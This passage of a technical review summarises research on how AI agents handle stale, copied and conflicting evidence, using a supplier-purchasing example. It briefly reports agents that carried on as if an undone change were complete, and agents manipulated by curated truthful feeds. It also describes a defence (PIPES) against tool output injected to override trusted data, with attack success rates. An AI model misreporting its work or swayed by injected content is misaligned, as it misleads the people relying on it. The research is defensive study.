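The scenarios were artificial, with six memories and a few scripted events, and the same author ran all the replications. The scenarios show what agents do when a constraint has gone stale, but not how often constraints go stale. Models also differed widely. In primary-run episodes where a constraint had been withdrawn and checking was optional, Claude Opus 5 never checked the constraint's source, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so about three-quarters of the time.

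### How staleness spreads

From the 97% in claim A, the agent may have concluded that the supplier meets the delivery requirement, and from that, that the company should sign. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a memory system that, like StateGraph, keeps links between such records. When new evidence arrives, a language model judges which records it replaces. A program then follows the links and gives each affected record a new state. In the purchasing example, the result would look like this:

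| State | Meaning | Example after the day 95 report |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Can support current decisions | The factory could make 1,000 units a month on day 90 |
| Needs verification | Depends on evidence that has changed | The supplier meets the delivery requirement |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | The recommendation to sign |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | On-time delivery is 97% |

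If the program reaches a record by more than one route, the record gets whichever state is lower in the table. Records without a link to the change stay active, even if their wording is similar.

"Needs verification" is a sensible state for a derived claim, which may still be true after the change. The reason for marking the recommendation historical is less clear, since the claim behind it only needs rechecking. For a purchasing system, it would be simpler to mark both as needing verification and have the agent redo them in order.

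PACMI also keeps the old text. In the tests, it correctly answered all the questions about the past, while a rival method that overwrote outdated memories correctly answered 42% of them.

PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Much of this advantage came from a separate step that detects when a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, PACMI got 50 of 100 such questions wrong instead of 3. When it did not mark records derived from stale ones as stale too, total errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.0574). Wang and colleagues point out that each case had only six memories, so the model nearly always received the new evidence anyway.

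Spreading status changes to derived records probably matters more for a gate, which reads a claim's status and may never receive the new evidence. With that step turned off, the program missed the affected derived records in all 100 cases, and a gate would have accepted them. But the researchers supplied the links between records, and the correct states followed automatically from those links, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work if an agent had to record the links as it went along.

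### When the new version is missing

Sometimes a program can tell that a source has changed but can't read the new version. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) addresses this in a memory for coding agents. For each claim, the memory stores a hash of the exact content an earlier agent checked, such as one table entry. When a new version of the source arrives, a program hashes the same part again. If the hashes match, the claim is unaffected. If they differ and the new content is available, an agent can check the claim again. If the new content is missing, the claim is "unprovable".

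In one example, a table lists a basic rate of 0.10 and a VIP rate of 0.80, and the agent maintains a program that copies both. The next version has the same basic rate but omits the VIP rate. The agent should stop claiming that its VIP rate is correct, but leave 0.80 in the program as the last verified value. Any new rate would be a guess, and deleting the old one might break a working program.

The purchasing agent would be in a similar position if the supplier's website listed a report dated day 95 but the file wouldn't open. Claim A would be unusable, with the reason "source replaced, new version unreadable". The agent could keep the 97% as the last confirmed figure and ask the supplier for the report.

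Hashing single entries prevents many false alarms. In the test software that Hsu and colleagues generated, an update affected about 17 of 96 functions, but a check on whole files flagged about 88. But the memory must list every entry a claim depends on. If the list omits an entry, a change to that entry triggers no warning and the claim still looks current. For example, if the record for claim E listed only the inspection report, a change to the contract would go undetected. Hsu and colleagues suggest having a program work out the dependencies from the code and compare them with the list.

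In tests of the memory on seven generated pieces of software, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which claims still held more accurately with the hashes than with ordinary notes or no notes on all seven. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes with the hashes, but often did equally well without them. None of the agents invented the missing content. When earlier versions of the source are available, comparing them directly with the current one is simpler. In an early round, agents found the previous version in 19 of 24 sessions and used it to see what had changed.

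### Checking again just before acting

A freshness check is valid only at the moment it runs. An agent might check the delivery record on the morning of day 100, spend several hours on the contract terms, and sign in the afternoon. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) simulates this gap between checking and acting. Eight sources each feed three derived documents, which record the version of the source they used. After the program plans an action but before it commits to it, the simulation reissues one source as a new version with the same value.

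Without a re-check at the end, the program committed to outdated documents in 8 of 8 cases, whether it checked only that the current values were right or looked for changed sources during planning. It committed to outdated documents in 0 of 8 cases when it read the version numbers again at the moment of commitment.

The new version always arrived between planning and commitment, so these counts illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate how often it causes trouble. The documents cited superseded records, but the values were still correct and the new versions supported the claims, so the claims weren't stale in the sense used here. An outdated citation can still matter, for example when a contract must refer to the price list currently in force.

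Heng also tested agents running GPT-6 Sol on simulated customer service for a phone company. In 10 runs, a figure changed after the agent read it but before the agent acted. An ordinary guard, which checked whether company policy allowed the action, let the agent act on the old figure in all 10. A guard that also re-checked what the agent had read prevented this every time. The benchmark's scoring didn't count acting on the old figure as an error, so the scores didn't show the difference between the two guards.

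For a re-check to be reliable, the program must record everything that influenced the decision, and every change to a source must produce a new version number. The program must also re-check and act in a single step, so that nothing can change in between. Heng shows that the outcome is then the same as if the agents had taken turns. The hardest part is knowing what influenced a language model. A quote that the agent read five turns ago may have shaped the order it places now, even if the order doesn't mention it. To be safe, the program could treat everything in the agent's context as an influence, but this would cause more re-checks and interruptions.

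An agent's claims about its own actions can go stale too. In another 15 runs, the simulation silently undid a change the agent had made. With the ordinary guard, the agents nearly always continued as if the job was done. When a program monitored the result and sent one notice, they redid the change in all 15 runs.

A company can re-check a record and act on it in a single step inside its own database, but it can't stop a supplier from publishing a new report while somebody is signing the contract. The purchasing agent should therefore search again for newer records immediately before signing. The company can also have the supplier confirm in the contract that it has issued no later delivery report.

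## Telling independent sources from copies

Claim C, that the supplier is financially sound, would pass the earlier checks. Three articles are cited for it, each supports it, and nothing newer contradicts them. But all three are rewrites of the same press release, so the agent has only one source for the claim.

### What a copy adds

Suppose that before reading anything, the company puts the probability that the supplier is sound at 0.30, and that a favourable report is three times as likely to appear if the supplier is sound as if it isn't. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 3. To update the probability, a program converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, and converts the result back to a probability.

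The starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. One report raises them to 0.43 × 3 = 1.29, or a probability of 1.29 / 2.29 = 0.56. If the program treats the three articles as independent, it multiplies the starting odds by 3 once for each article and gets odds of 11.6, or a probability of 0.92.

The correct probability for three copies is 0.56. Once the press release is out, a newspaper that reprints it without checking will do so whether or not the supplier is sound, so the reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. If the company's rule were to sign above 0.90, counting the copies as independent sources would be enough to get the contract signed. Even 0.56 is on the high side, since a struggling company also has good reason to issue a positive press release.

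Some rewrites add a little evidence. A journalist might call the supplier's bank and drop the story if the bank sounded worried, so publication would be some evidence for the claim. If the second and third articles each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the probability would be 0.65. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) builds tests of this kind, with four levels of dependence between reports and an exact answer for each. In practice nobody knows whether the ratio is 1.2 or 1.0, so it is better for a gate to count related articles as one source.

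### The disjoint-root rule

To count sources properly, a program has to trace each one back to where it started. He and Yu, whose typed provenance keeps guesses apart from observations, also give a rule for this. The program follows the recorded links from an item back to its source roots and keeps the roots that the company's policy accepts. If R(u) and R(v) are the accepted roots of items u and v, the two are independent only if

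R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

Items count as independent when each has at least one accepted root and they have no accepted root in common. Without the first condition, two anonymous forum posts with no recorded roots would count as independent because they share no roots.

The table applies the rule to claim C, with some further evidence the company might find.

| Evidence that the supplier is sound | Accepted roots | Independent of the first article? |
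|---|---|---|
| First article | Press release | – |
| Second and third articles | Press release | No |
| An article that adds an interview with the supplier's bank | Press release, interview | No, though the interview would be if recorded separately |
| An unsigned forum post | None | No |
| A reference from the bank | The bank's records | Yes |

Suppose the company requires two independent sources for claims about a supplier's finances before it signs a contract of this size. Claim C has one root, so the gate should mark it unusable, with the reason "one source root, two required". Claim E also has one source, but that source is the company's own inspection, and a company can reasonably require less confirmation for its own staff's measurements than for a supplier's statements about itself.

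A stricter policy might not accept a supplier's press release as a root for claims about the supplier's own finances. None of the three articles would then have an accepted root.

Somebody also has to decide how far back to trace a claim to find its root. The press release and an interview with the supplier's finance director are separate documents, but both come from the supplier. The figures in a credit agency's report might come from the supplier too. For a claim about solvency, it is safer to treat the supplier as the root of all three.

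### When nobody recorded the lineage

Most articles don't list their sources, so a program has to look for signs of copying, most obviously similar text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies at other outlets. Its program split the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words, then linked two articles if about 60% or more of the runs found in either appeared in both. It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the archive and many near-copies were missing.

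In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story and 40 came from newspapers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages. (An AI assistant drafted these labels, and two of the researchers checked a portion of them.)

Copied text is easy to disguise by rewording it. The program recognised 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and last 30% of their text, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded.

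Metales and colleagues therefore also tried comparing facts instead of wording. For an earlier report o and a later report r, a program collects the names, dates, amounts and quotations in each, E(o) and E(r), and calculates the share of the later report's items that are new:

N = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|.

A report with N below 0.4 counts as a copy. This threshold caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. But it caught 11 of 63 pairs of real articles that shared a source. Journalists who rework a press release or an agency story usually add names and figures, and the articles behind claim C may well have been written this way. Comparing five-word runs distinguished these pairs from independent ones better, because some journalists leave long passages intact. Searching all three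 articles for whole phrases from the press release would therefore be worthwhile.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared wording, and *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) calculates how much stronger. Two careful sources will often give the same right answer, since there is only one, but they will seldom make the same mistake by chance. Let ε be the probability that a source gets a value wrong, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the probability that a copier copies any given value. The probabilities below use ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the settings for a test on real data in the paper.

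| For one question, two sources give | If they are independent | If one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same false value | ε²/n = 0.0004 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n = 0.16 | 400 |
| The same true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Different values | 0.36 | (1 − c) × 0.36 = 0.07 | 0.2 |

The calculation starts from a probability of 0.2 that a given pair of sources is related, which is odds of 0.25. A single shared mistake raises the odds to 100, or a probability of 0.99. Reaching the same odds would take 33 shared true values.

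The ratio of 400 depends on the sources being fairly accurate. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources that are right only a fifth of the time give the same wrong capital for a US state, and the ratio is about 49. The ratio should also be lower for common mistakes, since two directories that list the supplier's old address may each have independently failed to update it.

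A program can't spot shared mistakes without knowing which values are false, and it can't work that out by voting if some of the votes are copies. Dong and colleagues' program estimates the true values, uses them to estimate who copied whom, gives copied values less weight, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. They tested it on listings of 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results for 100 of the books against the author lists on their covers. A simple majority vote among the shops got 71 of the 100 right. Discounting likely copies raised this to 83, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89. The shops copied most often were not especially reliable, since a vote among the top ten got only 58 right.

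*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. It also fails when copiers disguise their copying. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, 1,000 plain copiers couldn't get a single false value accepted, but six were enough when they copied only about half their values and filled in the rest at random.

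Authorship and dates can also help. A program can look for an agency credit, a shared byline, a common owner, or the same press contact at the end of two articles. Publication order is harder to interpret. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, suggest looking for two sources that make the same unusual updates at about the same time. A source that often publishes first is also less likely to be the copier. But they warn that some copiers look different from the original because they update late, and that a slow independent source can look like a copier. They add that a source may copy on one subject and do its own work on another. If a source is much more accurate on the values it shares with another source than on its other values, it probably copied the shared ones.

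These signs can all reveal that two sources are related, but finding none doesn't show that they are independent. For a consequential decision, a gate should therefore count sources of unknown lineage as one. However, in the shared-memory experiment described earlier, a rule that required two sources that weren't near-copies also kept out most of the true claims. An agent that needs a second source for claim C will probably do better to request a bank reference, whose origin is known, than to look for a fourth article.

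### How language models count copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether models detect copying on their own by asking four models whether claims were true. The researchers varied the number of reports, their wording and the invented outlets that published them. The most informative claims were 80 false ones about invented people, because the models had only the reports to rely on. Three identical copies of a report should make a model no more likely to accept a claim than a single report does.

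| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies at three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies at one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

(The figures are the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.)

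Llama 3.2 and phi4, small models that run on a local computer, were far more likely to accept a claim after three copies at three outlets than after one report. The outlets' names mattered as well as the repetition, since Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report. All four are older models, so current ones may do better.

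Rewording makes copies more persuasive to some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, even though nothing showed that the reports were independent. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) similarly reports that models answering questions from retrieved documents favoured several paraphrases of one piece of evidence over separate pieces of evidence when the documents didn't conflict.

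Adding a note about the copying had mixed results. It barely changed the answers of Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the false claims, but it also rejected every true claim about invented people, which it could judge only from the same kind of reports. It had accepted 64% of the false claims when given one report, so if it were only counting sources, its acceptance rate should have returned to about that level. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable. A purchasing agent that reacted this way to a note on claim C might drop a sound supplier.

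Removing the copies before the model reads anything works better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, ran their copy detectors, and showed the model one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% when the copies were reprints, and from 67% to 14% when a language model had rewritten them. It fell only to 34% when the rewriting model also invented details to make the copies look like fresh reporting. Removing copies also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The 9% figure overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same text detector to find the reprints for the test. Removing copies made no difference when two sources made the same false claim without copying each other.

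A gate that counts the remaining groups is easier to fool, because every copy the detector misses counts as a new source. If a detector catches 92% of copies and its misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of ten copies gets through is 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%. For the two extra articles behind claim C, it would be 15%. In practice, the misses cluster in a few articles. When the researchers had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, the fact-based detector missed at least one copy for 15% of the articles, compared with the 46% expected if misses were unrelated. An attacker can still raise the chance of getting a copy through by sending more of them.

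### Corroboration in the Isnad-Rijal framework

A system that doesn't let copies strengthen a claim still needs a way to let independent sources do so. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows one from the study of hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Each hadith comes with an isnad, the chain of people who passed it on, and scholars of rijal graded those people for honesty and accuracy. In Raja's Isnad-Rijal framework, the narrators are documents, programs that extract text, and particular versions of models, and a chain gets the grade of its weakest narrator.

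A second chain with the same claim can raise that grade if the two chains are independent. At least one of the supporting chains must meet a minimum grade, so weak chains can't raise the claim's grade on their own. No amount of support can raise a claim above the "sound" tier. To judge independence, the framework compares the narrators, the upstream sources and the families of the models involved. This is stricter than the disjoint-root rule, because two summaries of different documents have different roots but could contain the same misreading if models from the same family wrote both.

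Raja first planned to test this on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, but too few of them appeared in both sources. He then ran three separate tests. In an easy test that matched identical sentences, the framework raised the grade in 68 of 136 pairs. It raised the grade in all 603 pairs of matching sentences from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and in all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks by different authors.

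A rule that always changed the grade would also score 603 out of 603, so the controls matter more. Raja ran eight cases in which the grade should stay the same, such as those with a shared model family, a shared upstream source, or supporting chains below the minimum grade. The framework got all eight right. He ran them only on the Wikipedia material, so the perfect score on the textbooks doesn't show whether the framework would leave a grade unchanged there when it should.

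The weak chains were also artificial, because the texts were good and Raja created each weak chain by giving a low grade to one of the programs that had processed it. The tests therefore show that the rule works as written, but not that claims from bad sources are more likely to be true once the framework has upgraded them. As Raja acknowledges, people often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones. Many of the 603 pairs would then share an unrecorded root. In a small sample of those pairs, only 65% clearly stated the same fact.

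### Votes among agents that share a source

Developers often have several agents judge a claim and go with the majority. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,090 rumours from six public events. Five instances of a model each read the same simulated social media feed. Its posts were truthful, but the researchers had chosen and arranged them to suggest a rumour that no single post established. Under a majority vote, the agents still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When another model read the feed and all five agents' reports and then decided, it accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

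The feeds were built to mislead, so ordinary feeds would presumably cause fewer errors. But the experiment shows why five votes can be worth little more than one. The agents had the same evidence and model, so they tended to fill gaps in the evidence the same way.

If five agents each have a 30% chance of being wrong about a claim and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong 16% of the time. If all five are wrong whenever the article they read is wrong, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, just like a single agent. Most real cases fall in between. When n agents give scores whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their scores is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. Five agents with a correlation of 0.4 are therefore equivalent to 1.9 independent agents. Adding more agents with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above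 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. *RAL2M* (2026) had models from five families judge the same items, and the correlations between their verdicts ranged from 0.04 to 0.51. Some of that agreement is harmless, because two good judges will often both be right. The four lowest correlations all involved Mistral, the least accurate of the five, so low correlation alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

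An agent reviewing another agent's work can also miss mistakes because both run on the same model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models more readily adopt a wrong answer from outside if they already considered it plausible, and agents that share a model are likely to find the same wrong answers plausible.

A vote can still catch unrelated errors, such as one agent in three misreading a date, but it adds no evidence about the supplier. If three agents read the three articles and all vote that the supplier is sound, the gate should record three votes and one source root, and claim C remains unusable. To get more evidence, the company would have to send the agents to different sources, such as the supplier's audited accounts and its bank.

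## Deciding what to do when sources conflict

Claim D puts the unit price at 41 euros, and the supplier's current quote supports it. The company's purchasing system, which is just as current, lists 46 euros. No newer record has replaced either figure, so the agent can't choose between them by date. It should first check that both prices refer to the same thing.

### Real and apparent conflicts

Two statements that look incompatible may both be right if they differ in date, scope, unit, definition or detail.

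| Difference | Two statements | Why both can be right |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A firm has 480 employees; it has 510 | The first figure is for March, the second for September |
| Scope | A retailer has 60 shops; it has 45 | The second figure leaves out shops abroad |
| Unit | A tank holds 1,000; it holds 264 | The first figure is in litres, the second in US gallons |
| Definition | A town has 4,000 unemployed people; it has 5,500 | The first figure counts people claiming benefits, the second everyone looking for work |
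| Detail | The *Titanic* sailed on 10 April 1912; it sailed in April 1912 | The second date is less precise |

The *Titanic* example comes from *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), in which expert annotators classified the search results for 458 questions. To tell real conflicts from apparent ones, they considered whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. The sources agreed apart from wording and detail for 161 questions, and gave different but compatible answers for 115. For 62, some sources were out of date. Current sources disagreed for the other 120, about a quarter of the total. Nearly all of these conflicts involved rival opinions or research findings, and only five involved false information. The researchers picked questions likely to produce disagreement, so real conflicts are probably rarer in ordinary searches.

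Short extracts can make compatible sources look incompatible. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts on the results page contained dates such as 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car. A checker should read the text around both figures before it reports a conflict.

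### Testing claim D

Both prices are in euros and apply on day 100, and a gap of five euros is too large to come from rounding. That leaves a difference in scope or definition, which for a price mostly means a difference in what the buyer gets.

The agent can first check whether tax explains the difference between 41 and 46 euros, which would require a rate of about 12%. If the rate that applies is 20%, for example, 41 euros would become 49.20, so tax alone couldn't explain the difference. A delivery charge of five euros per unit would explain it exactly, but so would many other guesses, so the agent needs to find the delivery terms in both records. It should also compare the part numbers and order quantities, since suppliers often charge less for large orders.

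Suppose both records exclude tax, include delivery, and name the same part and quantity. Then nothing explains the difference between them, and claim D's sources conflict. At 800 units a month, the difference would come to 48,000 euros over a year.

### Ways to settle a conflict

| Method | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of authority for each kind of fact | The company sets the order in advance, and the same sources always give the same result | The higher-ranking source is sometimes wrong |
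| Most specific source | A quote for this order reflects terms that a general price list leaves out | A detailed statement can still be false |
| Weight of independent sources | Several weaker sources can correct a stronger one | Somebody has to know how accurate each source is |
| New measurement | It adds evidence instead of choosing between old records | It takes time, and some events can't be measured again |
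| A person's ruling | A person can consider circumstances that no rule covers | It is slow, and the person may know no more than the agent |

Ranking sources by authority works best when each kind of fact has its own ranking. A benchmark discussed below uses a general ranking that puts official regulatory documents first, then research institutions, credible media, company communications and personal blogs. This order is sensible for checking whether a regulator has approved a medicine. But it would place a supplier's quote near the bottom as a source for the supplier's prices, even though the supplier sets them. A purchasing company might instead rank the certification body first for certificates, its own delivery log first for punctuality, and a signed quote first for prices.

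Weighing independent sources is harder than counting them. Suppose an official register is right 99% of the time and each of three independent directories is right 80% of the time. The register lists a supplier as licensed and all three directories list it as unlicensed. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the supplier is licensed are

0.99 × 0.2³ : 0.01 × 0.8³ = 0.0079 : 0.0051,

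which is a probability of 61%. The register is still more likely to be right, but hardly by enough to act on. If the three directories had copied one another, they would count as one source, and the probability would be 96%. A simple majority vote would pick "unlicensed" both times.

A new measurement helps only if it doesn't depend on the records in dispute. Querying the purchasing system a second time would return 46 euros again. A person who rules on the conflict may also rely on those records, so they should see both values and where each came from. The program should then record who made the ruling, why, and which decision it was for, because a ruling can go stale like any other evidence.

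### A ranking that applies only to conflicts

A program that ranks its sources by authority can lose useful information if it ignores every low-ranking one. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a program that avoids this. It screens the output of an agent's tools before the agent reads it, and uses its ranking only when content from a lower-ranking source contradicts, or is meant to override, data from a higher-ranking one.

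In one example, a user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Each restaurant writes its own descriptive tags, while the delivery platform supplies the ratings. A restaurant rated 3.9 falsely claims in its tags that the platform rates it 4.9. PIPES flags the claim because the platform's own data contradicts it. The restaurant could still use its tags to describe its food, since a low rank alone isn't a violation.

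PIPES also checks whether each piece of content is the expected kind, so a rating in a tags field would fail even if the rating were correct. The company decides whether the program removes flagged content, adds a warning, blocks the whole response or asks a person.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested removal against an attacker that had ten attempts per case and could read the defence's reasoning after each failure. The attacks' average success rate fell from 84.7% to 2.3% for agents running Gemma 4 31B, and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, the agents did their ordinary tasks slightly better than before. These figures are for both checks together, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed. Each attack also changed only one part of one response.

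The program doesn't check whether content is true, so a false value from the expected source will pass if no higher-ranking source contradicts it. The ranking also can't settle claim D unless the company has already decided which ranks higher, quotes or its purchasing system.

### Majorities and model confidence

If nobody sets a rule for conflicting sources, the model determines which one the agent follows. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models resolve such conflicts. They used fictional people, organisations and events from an existing dataset so that the models couldn't rely on training. They altered one fact about each, such as a date of birth, and gave each model the original and altered versions as two equally plausible tables. The resulting dataset had 7,440 such pairs.

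When the researchers attributed the tables to made-up sources, 11 of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, which is a reasonable default. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's single table. The second copy moved the models' preferences by an average of 34 percentage points when it came from another user, and by nearly as much, 30 points, when it came from the same user. When the table appeared once, under both users' names, preferences moved by only 6 points.

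The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition usually weakened the effect without restoring the original order of preference. For one small model, special training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect by almost 80%. A majority of documents is a poor reason to accept a claim, even when a program counts them, because they may be copies or may all be less reliable than the document that contradicts them.

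A confident answer is little evidence that the documents support it. Schuster and colleagues also let models choose "Can't be answered", which was the right choice when the models had two anonymous tables and no reason to favour either. Seven of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 3%. The test used models from 2024 and 2025 and didn't let them reason before answering, so current models may abstain more often.

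Two experiments suggest that models do better when a program keeps the sources apart. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) introduces a set of questions about conflicting company documents, in which the model must work out which document supports the answer. A method that contrasts the sources as the model writes beat giving the model all the documents at once, by an especially large margin on these questions.

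*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) shows how such methods can fail. It tests them on 300 examples with Chinese and English documents, some of which conflict. A specialised system did much better than a single call to a model, but so did a simple program with fixed rules, which got every answer right because the documents stated their answers in set phrases. When the researchers reworded the documents more naturally, the specialised system did worse than a single call. A version with access to privileged information still got every answer right, so the researchers concluded that the main difficulty was extracting each document's answer. This is a good reason for a purchasing system to store values, units and terms in separate fields, so that a program can compare them directly.

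### Whether search agents notice conflicts

An agent can also fail to mention that its sources conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a six-step check for this called CSEG. A language model checks the answer and its citations against the question and the documents the agent found, and stops at the first step the answer fails. The answer's score is the number of that step, or 7 if it passes all six.

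The researchers first applied the check to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had already passed Tencent's own test for correct answers.

| Step | What the answer must do | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing, relevant document for its main claim | 23 |
| 2 | Cite at least two documents that support the claim | 4 |
| 3 | Draw on at least two independent source roots | 85 |
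| 4 | Notice any conflict between the documents | 32 |
| 5 | Attribute each position to its source, or, if there is no conflict, summarise the documents without exaggerating or understating | 25 |
| 6 | Give good reasons for preferring one source, or admit that the evidence doesn't settle the matter | 2 |
| – | Passed every step | 85 |

Step 4 has three possible verdicts. "Consistent" means that the documents agree and the answer treats them that way. "Conflict identified" means that they disagree and the answer acknowledges it, and "conflict missed" means that the answer merges them into one conclusion without comment. Differences in detail or phrasing don't count as conflicts. (Step 6 now applies only to conflicts, but in this early audit it also covered answers based on consistent documents.)

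A third of the answers failed because their citations all led back to one source root. Judging from the counts, 54 of the 144 answers that reached step 4 had conflicting documents. The assistant missed the conflict in 32 of these, and in another 16 it mentioned the conflict without saying which source supported which position. It handled only five correctly from start to finish. The sample is small and comes from one service, mostly in Chinese, but all 54 answers were correct by Tencent's test, so checking only the final answer would have caught none of these failures.

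At step 6, an answer can pass without choosing a side, as long as it states clearly that the evidence is too weak to settle the conflict, names what is missing, and avoids a confident conclusion. This matters for training because an agent rewarded only for definite answers would learn to guess.

Ordinary answers rarely reach the later steps, so Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 cases covering every outcome. They took real questions and the documents found for them, added documents where a case needed a conflict or a second root, and rewrote each answer so that it would either fail at a chosen step or pass every step. Other language models checked the labels, and human experts decided which cases to keep.

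The benchmark tests models as judges, so its scores measure how often they spot mistakes rather than how often they make them. GLM-5.3-Flash gave the right score in 87% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 76% and GPT-OSS-120B in 60%, each at its best setting. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 53% to 42% when it reasoned for longer. The comparison includes only open models, partly because leading closed models had helped check the cases.

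In a separate test, models wrote new answers from the documents in the Yuanbao audit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 4.11 out of 7, Qwen3-8B 2.89 and GPT-OSS-120B 2.37. Yuanbao averaged 4.48, but only its answers had been filtered for correctness.

Training improved the judging of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 38% to 84%. The researchers then used the trained model to reward Qwen3-8B for well-grounded answers, and had an independent model score the results on 512 questions. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that scored at least 5 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

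Much of this gain came from basic citation habits. The number of answers that failed at step 1 fell from 186 to 20, so many more reached the conflict check. Among those that reached it, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%, and the share that passed every step stayed at 16%. The answers that newly reached step 4 may have involved harder questions, but there is little sign that the training made the agent much better at handling conflicts once it reached that step. The reward didn't include factual accuracy, and the researchers don't claim that the answers became more correct.

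### Withholding disputed values

If a conflict remains, the program can keep disputed information from the agent or pass it on with a warning. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach in a memory for coding agents. A language model extracts facts from messages and files, and fixed rules determine how the program handles them. User messages, tool results and code changes have the highest trust level, documents come next, and the agent's own statements come last.

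If a user says that the payments service runs on PostgreSQL 14 and an old help file names version 12, LEDGER gives the agent only version 14 and keeps version 12 for later audits. If a migration log later records version 16, that value replaces 14 because a log is as trusted as a user. When the memory has only the agent's own unconfirmed guess, it returns no value and gives the reason.

The best argument for withholding is that an agent can't act on a value it never receives. On questions where a document or the agent's own guess had contradicted the user, a model answered 31 of 67 correctly when it received the whole history and 62 with LEDGER. Islam and colleagues wrote both the system and the test, and contradictions in the test came only from low-trust sources, so the result shows only that LEDGER follows its trust ranking, not that the ranking is right. They acknowledge that a newer,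 correct document can't override a user's older statement.

Withholding too much also suppresses correct answers. After a rule change stopped documents from introducing a fact without confirmation, the system lost nine correct answers and avoided no wrong ones.

For claim D, LEDGER would hide the conflict from the agent. It would treat the purchasing system's price as a tool result and the quote as a document, which have different trust levels, so the agent would receive 46 euros whichever record came first. If both had the same trust level, the later arrival would replace the earlier one. A gate for consequential decisions should be stricter: when no rule set in advance favours either source, it should withhold both values and return the reason.

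### Showing the conflict

In *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex*, Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues (2026) prefer to keep disputed claims available. Their design stores an organisation's judgements along with the evidence for them. In one example, an organisation has concluded that a partner group is the best route into a climate programme in Kenya, partly because the group works in several counties there. If a different source then reports that the group has left, the conclusion becomes "contested". It ranks lower in searches, but people and agents can still find it, and anyone who uses it must see the conflict.

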